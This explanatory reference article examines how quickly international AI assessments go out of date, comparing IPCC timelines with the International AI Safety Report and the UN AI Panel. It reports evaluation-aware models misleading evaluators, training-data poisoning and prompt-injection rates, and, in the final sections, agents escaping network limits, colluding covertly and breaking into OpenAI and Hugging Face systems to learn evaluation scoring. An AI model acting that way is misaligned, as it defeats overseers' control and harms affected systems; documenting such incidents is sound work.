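# Can international scientific assessments of AI keep pace with AI progress?

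## The timing problem raised in 2023

In an international scientific assessment, a panel of experts reviews existing research so that governments can make decisions from a shared body of evidence. The panel judges how far to trust published findings and states how confident it is in each conclusion, usually without doing new experiments. Governments have long had standing assessments of climate change, biodiversity and the ozone layer. Two now exist for AI: the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025.

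An assessment describes its subject as it stood when its writers stopped reviewing research, and people use it until the next one comes out. This does little harm in a slow-moving science, but AI moves fast. The researchers who proposed an international panel on AI in 2023 gave the speed of change as one reason it might not work. How serious the problem is depends on which stages of an assessment take up the time. The climate panel, the first model they named, keeps unusually good records of how long each stage takes.

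### How the climate panel spends its time

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) splits each assessment among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts, and Working Group III ways of limiting climate change. A Synthesis Report then combines their results.

Work starts with scoping. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, nominated experts meet to draft an outline, and member governments then decide whether to proceed and, if so, agree on the scope, schedule and budget. De Pryck argues in *Governmental Approval* that governments come to own a report through the whole process, from this decision to the approval of the final text.

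Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leadership chooses among the nominees based on expertise, gender balance and geographical spread. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2021) reports that the leadership chose more than 700 authors for the sixth assessment, all unpaid.

The authors write three drafts. Any expert may register to comment on the first. Both experts and governments comment on the second, which comes with a short Summary for Policymakers. Only governments comment on the final version of that summary. The authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts, and the IPCC (2024) publishes the answers along with the drafts.

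The last step is approval, in which government delegates go through the summary line by line, with the authors in the room, until everyone agrees on the wording. The delegates "accept" the full report without negotiating its text. A lead author of the 2019 report on land, writing in ECO Magazine, described five days of line-by-line review with 195 governments, plus a reserve day that the meetings often use up. The process gives policymakers a summary that their own delegates have found clear and that their governments cannot easily disown.

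The sixth cycle's Working Group I report went through these steps on the following dates.

| Step | Dates | Comments received |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping meeting; governments approve the outline | May 2017; September 2017 | |
| Author selection announced | April 2018 | |
| Expert review of first draft | 29 April to 23 June 2019 | 23,462 |
| Expert and government review of second draft | 2 March to 5 June 2020 | 51,387 |
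| Evidence cut-off | 31 January 2021 | |
| Final government review of the summary | May to 20 June 2021 | 3,158 |
| Line-by-line approval | 26 July to 6 August 2021 | |
| Publication | 9 August 2021 | |

From scoping to publication took 51 months, and writing and reviewing the first two drafts took the largest share of them.

The evidence cut-off is the date after which new research no longer enters a report. According to a Scientific American account of an earlier cycle, the IPCC chose its literature deadlines to keep the review fully transparent, which would be impossible if authors kept adding papers that no reviewer had seen. For Working Group I, the cut-off fell just over six months before publication. The pandemic did not cause that gap, because the original timetable from the IPCC (2018) already had a cut-off of 30 September 2020 and an approval session in mid-April 2021, and the IPCC's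 *Changes to the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Strategic Planning Schedule* (2022) moved both dates back by about the same amount. Working Groups II and III each had a gap of just under six months.

Government review and approval, including the five weeks the authors spent preparing for the session, took up about half of Working Group I's six months. Finishing the final draft and the summary took most of the rest.

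The evidence was even older than that, because 31 January 2021 was only the deadline for a journal to accept a paper. Authors had to submit their papers to the journal by 31 December 2019, so the research behind the newest findings was at least 19 months old when the report came out. The Synthesis Report, with an approval session set for March 2023, relied on a physical science assessment that had closed to new papers more than two years earlier.

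Climate science can tolerate long gaps between assessments. When Working Group I revised its previous report's estimate of past warming after eight years of better data, the figure changed by 0.08°C. Governments also disagree about whether faster assessments would be better. Third World Network reported that, in a dispute over a shorter timetable for the seventh cycle, India objected that scientists in developing countries need a long time to get papers published, and Saudi Arabia said that haste would make the reports less comprehensive.

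The other two models have timelines of similar length. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires an assessment at least every four years. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, took about three years to produce the global assessment it published in 2019.

The IPCC can move faster on a narrow question. Its special report on 1.5°C of warming was in first-draft review in early October 2017, according to Future Earth's *Report on IPCC plenary and the sixth assessment cycle* (2017), and came out in 2018. Working Group I's original timetable allowed two years between first-draft review and publication. Special reports still go through line-by-line approval, so the time saved comes from a narrower subject and shorter drafting.

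### What Ho and colleagues proposed, and what they doubted

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that might govern advanced AI across borders. Its eleven authors, including Bengio, came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The first body, the Commission on Frontier AI, would be an intergovernmental panel that builds expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. It would assess topics such as dangerous dual-use capabilities, the effect of regulation on innovation, and who benefits.

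The case for an international scientific assessment of AI was that experts disagreed widely about AI's risks, that the disagreement might get worse, and that some dangers may need international action before they occur. Preparing for those dangers is hard without agreement on where the technology is heading.

One of the two main obstacles they saw was a thin research base. The IPCC's latest assessment drew on 14,000 papers, but no comparable body of research existed on the risks of advanced AI. Because the Commission could have little to review, they suggested that it also stimulate research by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and writing a common conceptual framework, as IPBES had done.

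The other obstacle was politicization. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between the scientists and governments with interests to defend, but noted that AI has no robust discipline like climate science to provide it. They also wanted broad geographical representation for legitimacy, but acknowledged that it might make consensus harder to reach on such a contested subject.

The 2023 paper describes future AI capabilities as hard to predict, "especially given the fast rate of progress", and advises choosing experts who can keep reinterpreting a changing landscape. It concludes that a Commission is a worthwhile aim but may not build consensus effectively, and that the pace of change may call for "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels". "Less" presumably applies to both adjectives, meaning such a panel would act faster and carry less political weight.

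That claim is more limited than it may look in hindsight. Ho and colleagues do not compare the IPCC's multi-year cycle with the intervals between new AI models. They say that standard setting tends to be slow and that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated, but both remarks concern the Advanced AI Governance Organization, a separate body that would write and perhaps monitor safety standards. In discussing the Commission, they treat the pace of AI progress mainly as something that makes the science hard. The worry that the Commission's reports would be out of date when published follows naturally from what they wrote, but readers have to make the comparison themselves.

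### How fast the subject moves

Anthropic's release dates give a first impression of how often new models appear. It released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, Claude 2 on 11 July and Claude 2.1 on 21 November, or one about every four months. Its *Release notes* (2026) list eight model launches between 5 February and 1 September 2026, about one a month. Some of these are cheaper or smaller models, so it is fairer to compare releases within a single line. Claude Opus got new versions on 5 February, 16 April, 28 May and 24 July, on average eight weeks apart. If an assessment had stopped taking evidence on 5 February 2026 and then taken as long as Working Group I to appear, Anthropic would have launched six more models before it was published.

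Counting releases says nothing about how much better each model is. For that, a common yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. They then ran each model on the tasks and fitted a curve:

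$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a human needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half.

The horizon, a measure of capability, rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over that period it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

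There are good reasons to distrust the horizon of any single model. Models do worse on messy tasks without clear feedback, and their horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the human times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks were estimated, not measured. The growth rate is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. Plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The check did not test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Working out how fast an assessment goes out of date requires only the doubling time.

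### The arithmetic of lag

Assessment lag is the time between a report's evidence cut-off and when a policymaker reads it. The formula below is this reference's own simplification and does not come from the literature.

Suppose a report appears $p$ months after its cut-off and its successor replaces it $n$ months later. On publication day its evidence is $p$ months old. On its last day as the current report, the evidence is $p + n$ months old. If people consult it evenly over that period, the average age is

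$$p + \frac{n}{2}$$

A capability that doubles every $d$ months has meanwhile grown by a factor of $2^{\text{age}/d}$.

For a yearly report that appears two months after its cut-off, $p = 2$ and $n = 12$, and the seven-month doubling time gives $d = 7$. The evidence is 8 months old on average when read, and by then the length of tasks the best model can do has grown by a factor of $2^{8/7}$, or about 2.2. If the best model at the cut-off could do 110-minute tasks, the best model eight months later can do tasks of about four hours. Just before the next edition, the evidence is 14 months old and the factor is 4.

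The table includes a six-year cycle with Working Group I's six-month gap and two hypothetical reforms of that cycle. One reform removes government review and approval, which saves three months, and the other keeps them but publishes every year.

| Schedule | $p$ | $n$ | Average age | Growth by then | Oldest age | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, quick to publish | 2 | 12 | 8 months | 2.2 | 14 months | 4 |
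| Six-year cycle | 6 | 72 | 42 months | 64 | 78 months | about 2,300 |
| Six-year cycle, no government approval | 3 | 72 | 39 months | about 48 | 75 months | about 1,700 |
| Yearly, with government approval | 6 | 12 | 12 months | 3.3 | 18 months | 5.9 |

The 2,300 figure assumes that one trend holds for six and a half years, so it isn't a reliable forecast. The comparison between the rows is more useful. Removing government approval from a six-year cycle barely helps, while publishing every year helps enormously even with government approval. So a "less institutionalized" panel like the one Ho and colleagues had in mind would gain little from skipping approval unless it also reported far more often. In practice the two changes are linked, because a process with three drafts and tens of thousands of comments cannot produce a report every year.

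The doubling time may also be shorter than seven months. When Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend to models from 2024 alone, they got a doubling time of 143 days, or about 4.7 months. At that rate, the quick yearly report is behind by a factor of about 3.3 on average and nearly 8 at the end of its year. Progress was still fast in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly ...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described quick gains in the skills that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them.

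The formula understates the age of an assessment's evidence because it treats that evidence as new on the cut-off date. A study that just makes the cut-off describes models tested some time before. Working Group I's submission deadline was more than a year before its cut-off, which shows how large this omitted delay can be.

In other respects it is too harsh. People probably read a report most in the weeks after it comes out, when it is least out of date. A time horizon four times as long also does not mean four times the risk. And much of an assessment goes out of date far more slowly. Several of the topics Ho and colleagues listed for the Commission, such as how regulation affects innovation or what keeps poorer countries from benefiting from AI, depend on institutions and infrastructure that change over years. The lag most affects findings about what the best models can and cannot do.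 A statement that no model can yet do some dangerous thing may be wrong after a single new release.

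## From yearly reports to Key Updates, 2023 to February 2026

The Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, a few months after Ho and colleagues published their proposal. On 2 November 2023, the governments there, including those of the United States and China, agreed to support an international report on the state of the science of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) describes a plan to summarise existing research without recommending policies, and to publish the report before the next summit.

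Summits have set the timetable ever since. An interim report came out before the Seoul summit of May 2024, the first full edition before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second edition before the India summit of February 2026. A major new model can appear at any point in this yearly cycle.

### Who writes the report and who can hold it up

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the original rules. The Chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with members nominated by some 30 governments and a few international organisations, meets at least twice per report to comment on drafts. The Chair seeks consensus among the panel but decides if it can't agree, and members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

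By the second edition, the writing team had more than 30 members. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two rounds of review. In the first, outside specialists comment on early drafts. In the second, a consolidated draft goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to use, and the panel gives "technical feedback only".

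This process leaves out most of the IPCC's slow steps. Governments do not approve an outline or nominate the authors, the rules do not require a written answer to every comment, and no delegates go through a summary line by line.

The rule on sources may save even more time. Because the field moves fast, Safety Report writers may cite work that has not been peer-reviewed if they judge it to be of high quality. They can cite a paper that went online last week, which avoids the 13-month wait between Working Group I's submission deadline and its cut-off.

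The trade-off is that the Safety Report has less authority. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. It resembles the "less institutionalized" panel that Ho and colleagues had in mind, including its weaker political standing. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international host.

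### The first edition and o3

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, after about six months of work. Experts disagreed on a lot, including what AI could already do. In *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government expected a final version by the end of the year and promised that it would "keep pace with the technology's development".

The first full edition, the work of 96 experts, appeared slightly late, on 29 January 2025, 55 days after its writing period ended on 5 December 2024. That gap was much shorter than the IPCC's six months, but it was still too long, because in that time OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which scored well above all previous models on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning.

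The team dealt with this by adding a Chair's note ahead of the key findings of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). In it, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. He also discussed R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that same January, as a sign that the cost of this kind of reasoning was falling.

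A note like this takes little time and effort to write, and it is hard to imagine the IPCC adding one after its delegates had agreed on a text. But the note didn't update the risk chapters. Bengio asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote them, so policymakers had to guess which conclusions still held. A later deadline might not have helped much. OpenAI had not released o3, and there was no public information about how it performed on open-ended, real-world work. The team could have reported the scores sooner, but nobody yet had the evidence to say what they meant for risk.

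### Two updates in six weeks

The first Key Update came out on 15 October 2025, eight and a half months after the first edition. In the foreword to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio explained that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that significant changes could happen within months and sometimes weeks. In AAP's press release, *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, he described the update as a bridge to the next full report.

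It was about a tenth as long as the first edition and covered only areas with a lot of new evidence, namely capabilities and their implications for a few risks. Two lead writers and a group of 16 produced it. The advisory panel and senior advisers took part as before, but the acknowledgements lack the long list of company and civil-society reviewers found in both full editions. So the time saved seems to have come from a narrower subject and, probably, a lighter review.

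The main revision concerned reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. In January, these models were new and their implications were unclear. By October, developers were training all major general-purpose models to work this way, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Much of the year's progress had therefore come without larger training runs. This matters to a government planning to regulate models by the computing power used to train them, because models can become more capable without using more of it.

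The update also changed the picture on several risks:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.
- In laboratory studies, some models recognised that they were under evaluation and misled the evaluators about their abilities or aims.
- In one study of cyberattacks, the share of real software vulnerabilities that leading models could exploit at the first attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30% during 2025. This figure comes from the article by Bengio and colleagues that accompanied the update.

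Other findings barely changed. Aggregate employment and wages had shifted little, and models still did poorly on realistic workplace tasks. This is a decent argument for short updates, which don't have to revise chapters on slow-changing topics.

Without the first Key Update, the first edition's evidence would have been about 8 months old on average while that edition was current, and 14 months old when the second edition replaced it. If the update's evidence ran to the end of August 2025, the update cut the average age of evidence on capabilities to just over 5 months and the maximum to about 10. Most of the remaining lag built up before the October update. An update in early August, halfway between the two editions, would have cut the maximum to about 8 months.

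The second Key Update followed on 25 November 2025, only 41 days later, and dealt with safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) present *Second Key Update* as the complement to the first update's account of new model capabilities, covering how developers, researchers and governments were responding to them. The subject had become more pressing partly because developers had added protections against biological misuse, and partly because the number of companies with published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models had more than doubled in a year, to at least 12.

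The findings were mixed. Attacks that slip malicious instructions into a model's input were succeeding less often, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant unwanted behaviour in a model.

The second update reduced lag less than the first. The next full edition arrived ten weeks later and covered the same ground, with a cut-off only days after the update came out. Its count of frameworks was still 12. A reader who skipped the November update and waited for February would have been ten weeks behind on safeguards, which, judging by that count, were changing more slowly than capabilities. Safeguards were a sensible subject, but the two updates left the first eight and a half months of the year uncovered.

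### How old the figures were

Three measures of capability show the lag in more detail: the time horizon, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of more than 2,500 very hard, expert-written questions in over 100 fields. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real-world software engineering problems. None of the documents records the best score known on its publication day, so the table gives the age of each figure instead.

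| Measure | Figure printed | Date of data | Document and publication date | Age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 26% correct | August 2025 | First Key Update, 15 October 2025 | about 2 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | over 60% solved | mid-2025 | First Key Update, 15 October 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| Time horizon at 50% success | over 2 hours | August 2025 | First Key Update, 15 October 2025 | about 2 months |
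| Time horizon at 50% success | just over 2 hours | probably August 2025 | Second edition, 3 February 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 25 to 30 minutes | by November 2025 | Second edition, 3 February 2026 | at least 2 months |

The first Key Update was slightly out of date when it was published. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% at the start of 2025 to 26% in August, or between two and three percentage points a month. If that pace held, the published figure was already about five points behind, a gap too small to change anybody's policy.

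The documents report the time horizon at different success rates, so the lower figure in the second edition does not mean that AI got worse. The first Key Update, from October, says that models could do tasks of over two hours, which is the figure for 50% success. The second edition's list of key developments says that they could "reliably" do tasks of about half an hour. "Reliably" must mean 80% success, because the chapters of Bengio and colleagues give 25 minutes in one place and 30 in another at that rate, and just over two hours at 50%.

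At matching rates, the second edition gave no newer figure than the first Key Update. Its 50% horizon is apparently the same August result, even though the edition took evidence until the end of November. By February that result was five or six months old. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the best models could by then do tasks of about three and a half hours. At the 4.7-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models, the horizon would be four and a half hours. The cut-off date therefore gives only a minimum age for any particular number.

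The growth rate may also have been out of date. According to Bengio and colleagues, the 50% horizon rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. It therefore at least tripled in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months. This estimate uses only two data points, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it agrees with the 2024 trend and with the first Key Update's comparison, in which the horizon rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year.

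The second edition kept the seven-month doubling time, which comes from a longer stretch of history, and used it to project that AI could do tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, at 80% success. An outdated growth rate distorts this projection more than an outdated score does. Starting from half an hour in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time reaches 24-hour tasks (three working days) in early 2029, while a 4.7-month doubling time reaches them in early 2028. The 80% horizon grew from under 10 minutes to about 30 during 2025, more slowly than the 50% horizon, so the slower projection may be right for 80% success, but a policymaker would still want to see both.

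### What the second edition changed

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, 65 days after its cut-off. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for the narrower scope: a careful assessment is most useful where uncertainty is high, and the UN Panel and others could cover the broader effects.

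The topics dropped from the second edition were mostly ones on which findings last longer. The remaining topics depend heavily on what the newest models can do, so the average page of the second edition probably goes out of date faster than the average page of the first. The smaller scope makes frequent publication easier but also more necessary.

The other big change was that the edition looked further ahead. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) worked with the team on four scenarios for 2030:

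- **Progress stalls.** AI quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of human support.
- **Progress slows.** AI becomes a useful assistant that can work with a computer and keep track of longer tasks, but it does not readily learn new skills.
- **Progress continues.** AI does many professional tasks that take people a month, with only high-level direction.
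- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work and sets its own intermediate goals.

Bengio and colleagues treat all four scenarios as plausible and do not give them probabilities. A new model changes the scenarios' relative likelihood without making the set obsolete, partly because they rule out so little. "Somewhere between a plateau and human-level remote workers" is a fair summary of expert opinion in early 2026, but a minister cannot use it to decide what to prepare for first.

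Forecasts are more useful because later events can prove them wrong. The edition included work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked experts to predict, among other things, scores on mathematics problems and the spread of self-driving vehicles. The experts expected driverless cars still to be in limited use in 2030. In a separate pilot study cited in the edition, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon fit six years' worth of progress into two, while skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. Anyone can later check these forecasts against what happened and adjust how much they trust the forecasters. Forecasts also give someone reading in August something to compare with the news, which a description of last November's models does not.

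The edition's plain statements about current systems were the most likely to go out of date. It judged that existing AI lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which it defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Less than eight months later Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the Panel used a broader definition and people did stop the incident. But someone who had read only the February text would have been badly unprepared for the September one.

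### The American absence

The United States withheld its backing from the second edition, as press reports said. The first edition listed a Commerce Department official on the advisory panel, and the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list of July 2025 still named a nominee from the same department. The second edition lists 29 countries, the same ones as the first edition except for the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions and then declined to back the final one. Its reasons are unclear.

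This had little effect on the report's substance. Researchers at American universities still wrote and advised, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the company reviewers. It doesn't seem to have delayed the report either, since no government could hold up publication by refusing to sign. But the report is now less able to give governments a shared starting point, which is its purpose, because the government with the most leading AI developers in its jurisdiction no longer backs it.

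### Since February 2026

No third Key Update or third edition seems to have come out since, and the team does not appear to have announced a date for either. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) page, revised on 1 June 2026, still lists the November document as the second of two. The first Key Update came eight and a half months after the first full edition, and by early December 2026 ten months had passed since the second edition.

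The second edition's evidence was by then a year old. The tasks that the best models can do would be about 3.3 times as long as at its cut-off if their length doubled every seven months, and about 6 times as long if it doubled every 4.7 months. The Key Updates of 2025 showed that the team could produce a short assessment within weeks of the evidence it relied on, but they did not commit anyone to producing another.

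## The UN Panel's annual reports and thematic briefs, 2025 and 2026

Unlike the Safety Report team, the UN Panel is required to publish regularly. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which requires a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Panel reviews existing research and presents the result at the Dialogue. It may also update the Assembly up to twice a year and issue thematic briefs, short documents on a single issue, when it thinks them necessary. These optional briefs are its main way of keeping up with AI progress between annual reports.

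The Panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons, however fast they develop. This boundary may be hard to maintain, since AI that can break into a company's computers can probably break into an army's.

### Governments choose the people, not the words

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus but had to vote on the Panel's members. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list with 117 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions (South Centre, 2026). The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote.

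Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

After that, governments have no formal say in the findings, and neither they nor the UN approve what the Panel writes. The Panel's members need to agree only loosely. In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". A single member presumably can't block a sentence, whereas a single government can at the IPCC.

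Requiring consensus among 40 people may make a report both more cautious and less current. Ressa told the Assembly on 19 June that such a group will "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She asked governments to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The newest findings about AI are often the most contested, so a rule of broad consensus may keep them out of a report even when they arrive before the cut-off.

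The Panel's independence was a compromise. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Governments could not agree on much else, so they passed a vague resolution that did not specify how the Panel would get its rules of procedure. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states to decide such matters. Oweke also doubts that the Panel can stay independent of industry, because four of its 40 members work primarily for large American technology companies.

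As with the Safety Report, skipping government approval saves months on every report at some cost in authority.

### A report in 120 days

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, 309 days after the resolution. Setting up the Panel took the first 189 days, and the Panel produced the report in the 120 days after its first meeting. Most of the setup will not need to be repeated, but members will have to be selected again when their three-year terms end.

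The members divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety, and gave each other access to all drafts and meetings. They also held a weekly plenary, so most had two or three meetings a week. In April they met in person in Madrid, where they settled the structure and scope and formed a small editorial group for urgent decisions. Bengio told the Assembly that further in-person meetings would be vital and asked governments to keep funding them.

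The report is "preliminary" because of the deadline. Bengio said it could not be comprehensive with under five months between the Panel's appointment and publication. The United Nations had described the July 2026 document as the Panel's inaugural annual report, but by June Bengio was saying that the first annual report would come in 2027. The Panel met its deadline by promising less, which was sensible because the Global Dialogue was opening in Geneva on 6 July whether or not the report was ready.

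The Panel may also have saved time on review. The Safety Report has outside reviewers, but the July text seems to have gone through no formal external review, since Bengio spoke of "potentially" setting up a way to consult experts outside the Panel.

The Panel says AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make them. To keep its own work current, the Panel promised to update the report progressively during the year, with thematic briefs on developments as they arose. Its press release called the Panel "designed to move with the technology" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). So far the Panel seems to have kept its promise by issuing briefs rather than by changing the report.

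### How the July figures aged

The report's chart of test scores runs to April or May 2026 (its two captions give different months), so the data were about two months old when the report was published. The most recent figures in the first Key Update were about as old when it came out.

One of the scores was 88% on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, up from 19% in January 2025. By September models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd (October 2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If both figures cover the same parts of the test, that six-point rise halved the share of problems that AI could not solve, from 12% to 6%. A score this close to the maximum can't rise much further even if the underlying ability improves a lot, so the printed figure will still look accurate later. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam had more room to rise. The best score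 went from 8% to 45% in 16 months, or 2.3 points a month, and at that pace the printed figure would have been about nine points too low by September.

Economic figures also changed, though their monthly changes matter less. The Panel reported a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. In August, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young ...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) put the gap at 19%. The Panel had compared its figure with Danish data showing almost no effect, and that contrast between countries is more useful to most governments than either number.

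The growth rate is harder to judge. According to a study cited by the Panel, the length of "certain software tasks" that leading systems can do doubled every four to seven months. In November, METR's Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, just below that range.

The two rates cover different sets of tasks. Most of the tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, and they were becoming too easy for the best models. The November update added tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

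The two figures probably do not cover the same period either. The seven-month figure matches the trend that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, and four months is close to the rate for more recent models. Early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* used METR's older tasks to compare growth of about threefold a year before 2024 with about tenfold a year since, or a doubling every 3.6 months. So the November figure may not mean that progress sped up after July, because someone looking only at recent models could have found the same rate before the Preliminary Report came out.

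METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on its new tasks with checkable answers. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. Because the tasks changed in between, this comparison is too rough to show whether a doubling time of 3.6 or four months is more accurate.

The width of the Panel's range, four to seven months, was a bigger problem for policymakers than its lower end. Over a year, the tasks AI can complete become 3.3 times as long with a seven-month doubling time, 8 times as long with a four-month doubling time, and 10 times as long at METR's newer rate. A policymaker who planned around four months in July was nearly right in November, but one who planned around seven was badly off.

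The Panel's prediction held up better than its statistics. It wrote that, if the trend continued, AI agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so the "days" part of the prediction came true within five months, at least at the 50% success rate METR uses. This does not show equally fast progress on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

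### The Hugging Face brief

The first thematic brief is the best test so far of how fast the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can respond to an event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI got around network restrictions, communicated with each other when they were supposed to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face's, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

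OpenAI's public account has entries from July onwards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes that account, which dates the agents' activity on OpenAI's own research computers to 19 July. METR published its investigation in August. The table gives a date range where only the month is known.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days before the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity begins | May | 113 to 143 |
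| Agents run commands on OpenAI's research computers | 19 July | 64 |
| OpenAI first publishes an account | July | 52 to 82 |
| METR publishes its investigation | August | 21 to 51 |
| The Panel publishes its brief | 21 September | 0 |

The Safety Report team also took about sixty-four days between cut-off and publication, so the Panel was about as quick at turning evidence into a document. The Panel gained time by not waiting for its next annual report, which would have delayed its coverage of the subject by another seven or eight months.

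Much of the 64 days also went on waiting for facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the event mainly as a security problem and only later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A UN brief written in July might have repeated the first interpretation. Unlike time spent on formatting or approval, this delay could not have been removed by a faster schedule without making the brief worse.

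The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes METR's investigation as a short review of set questions, not a full search for root causes. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration ...* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

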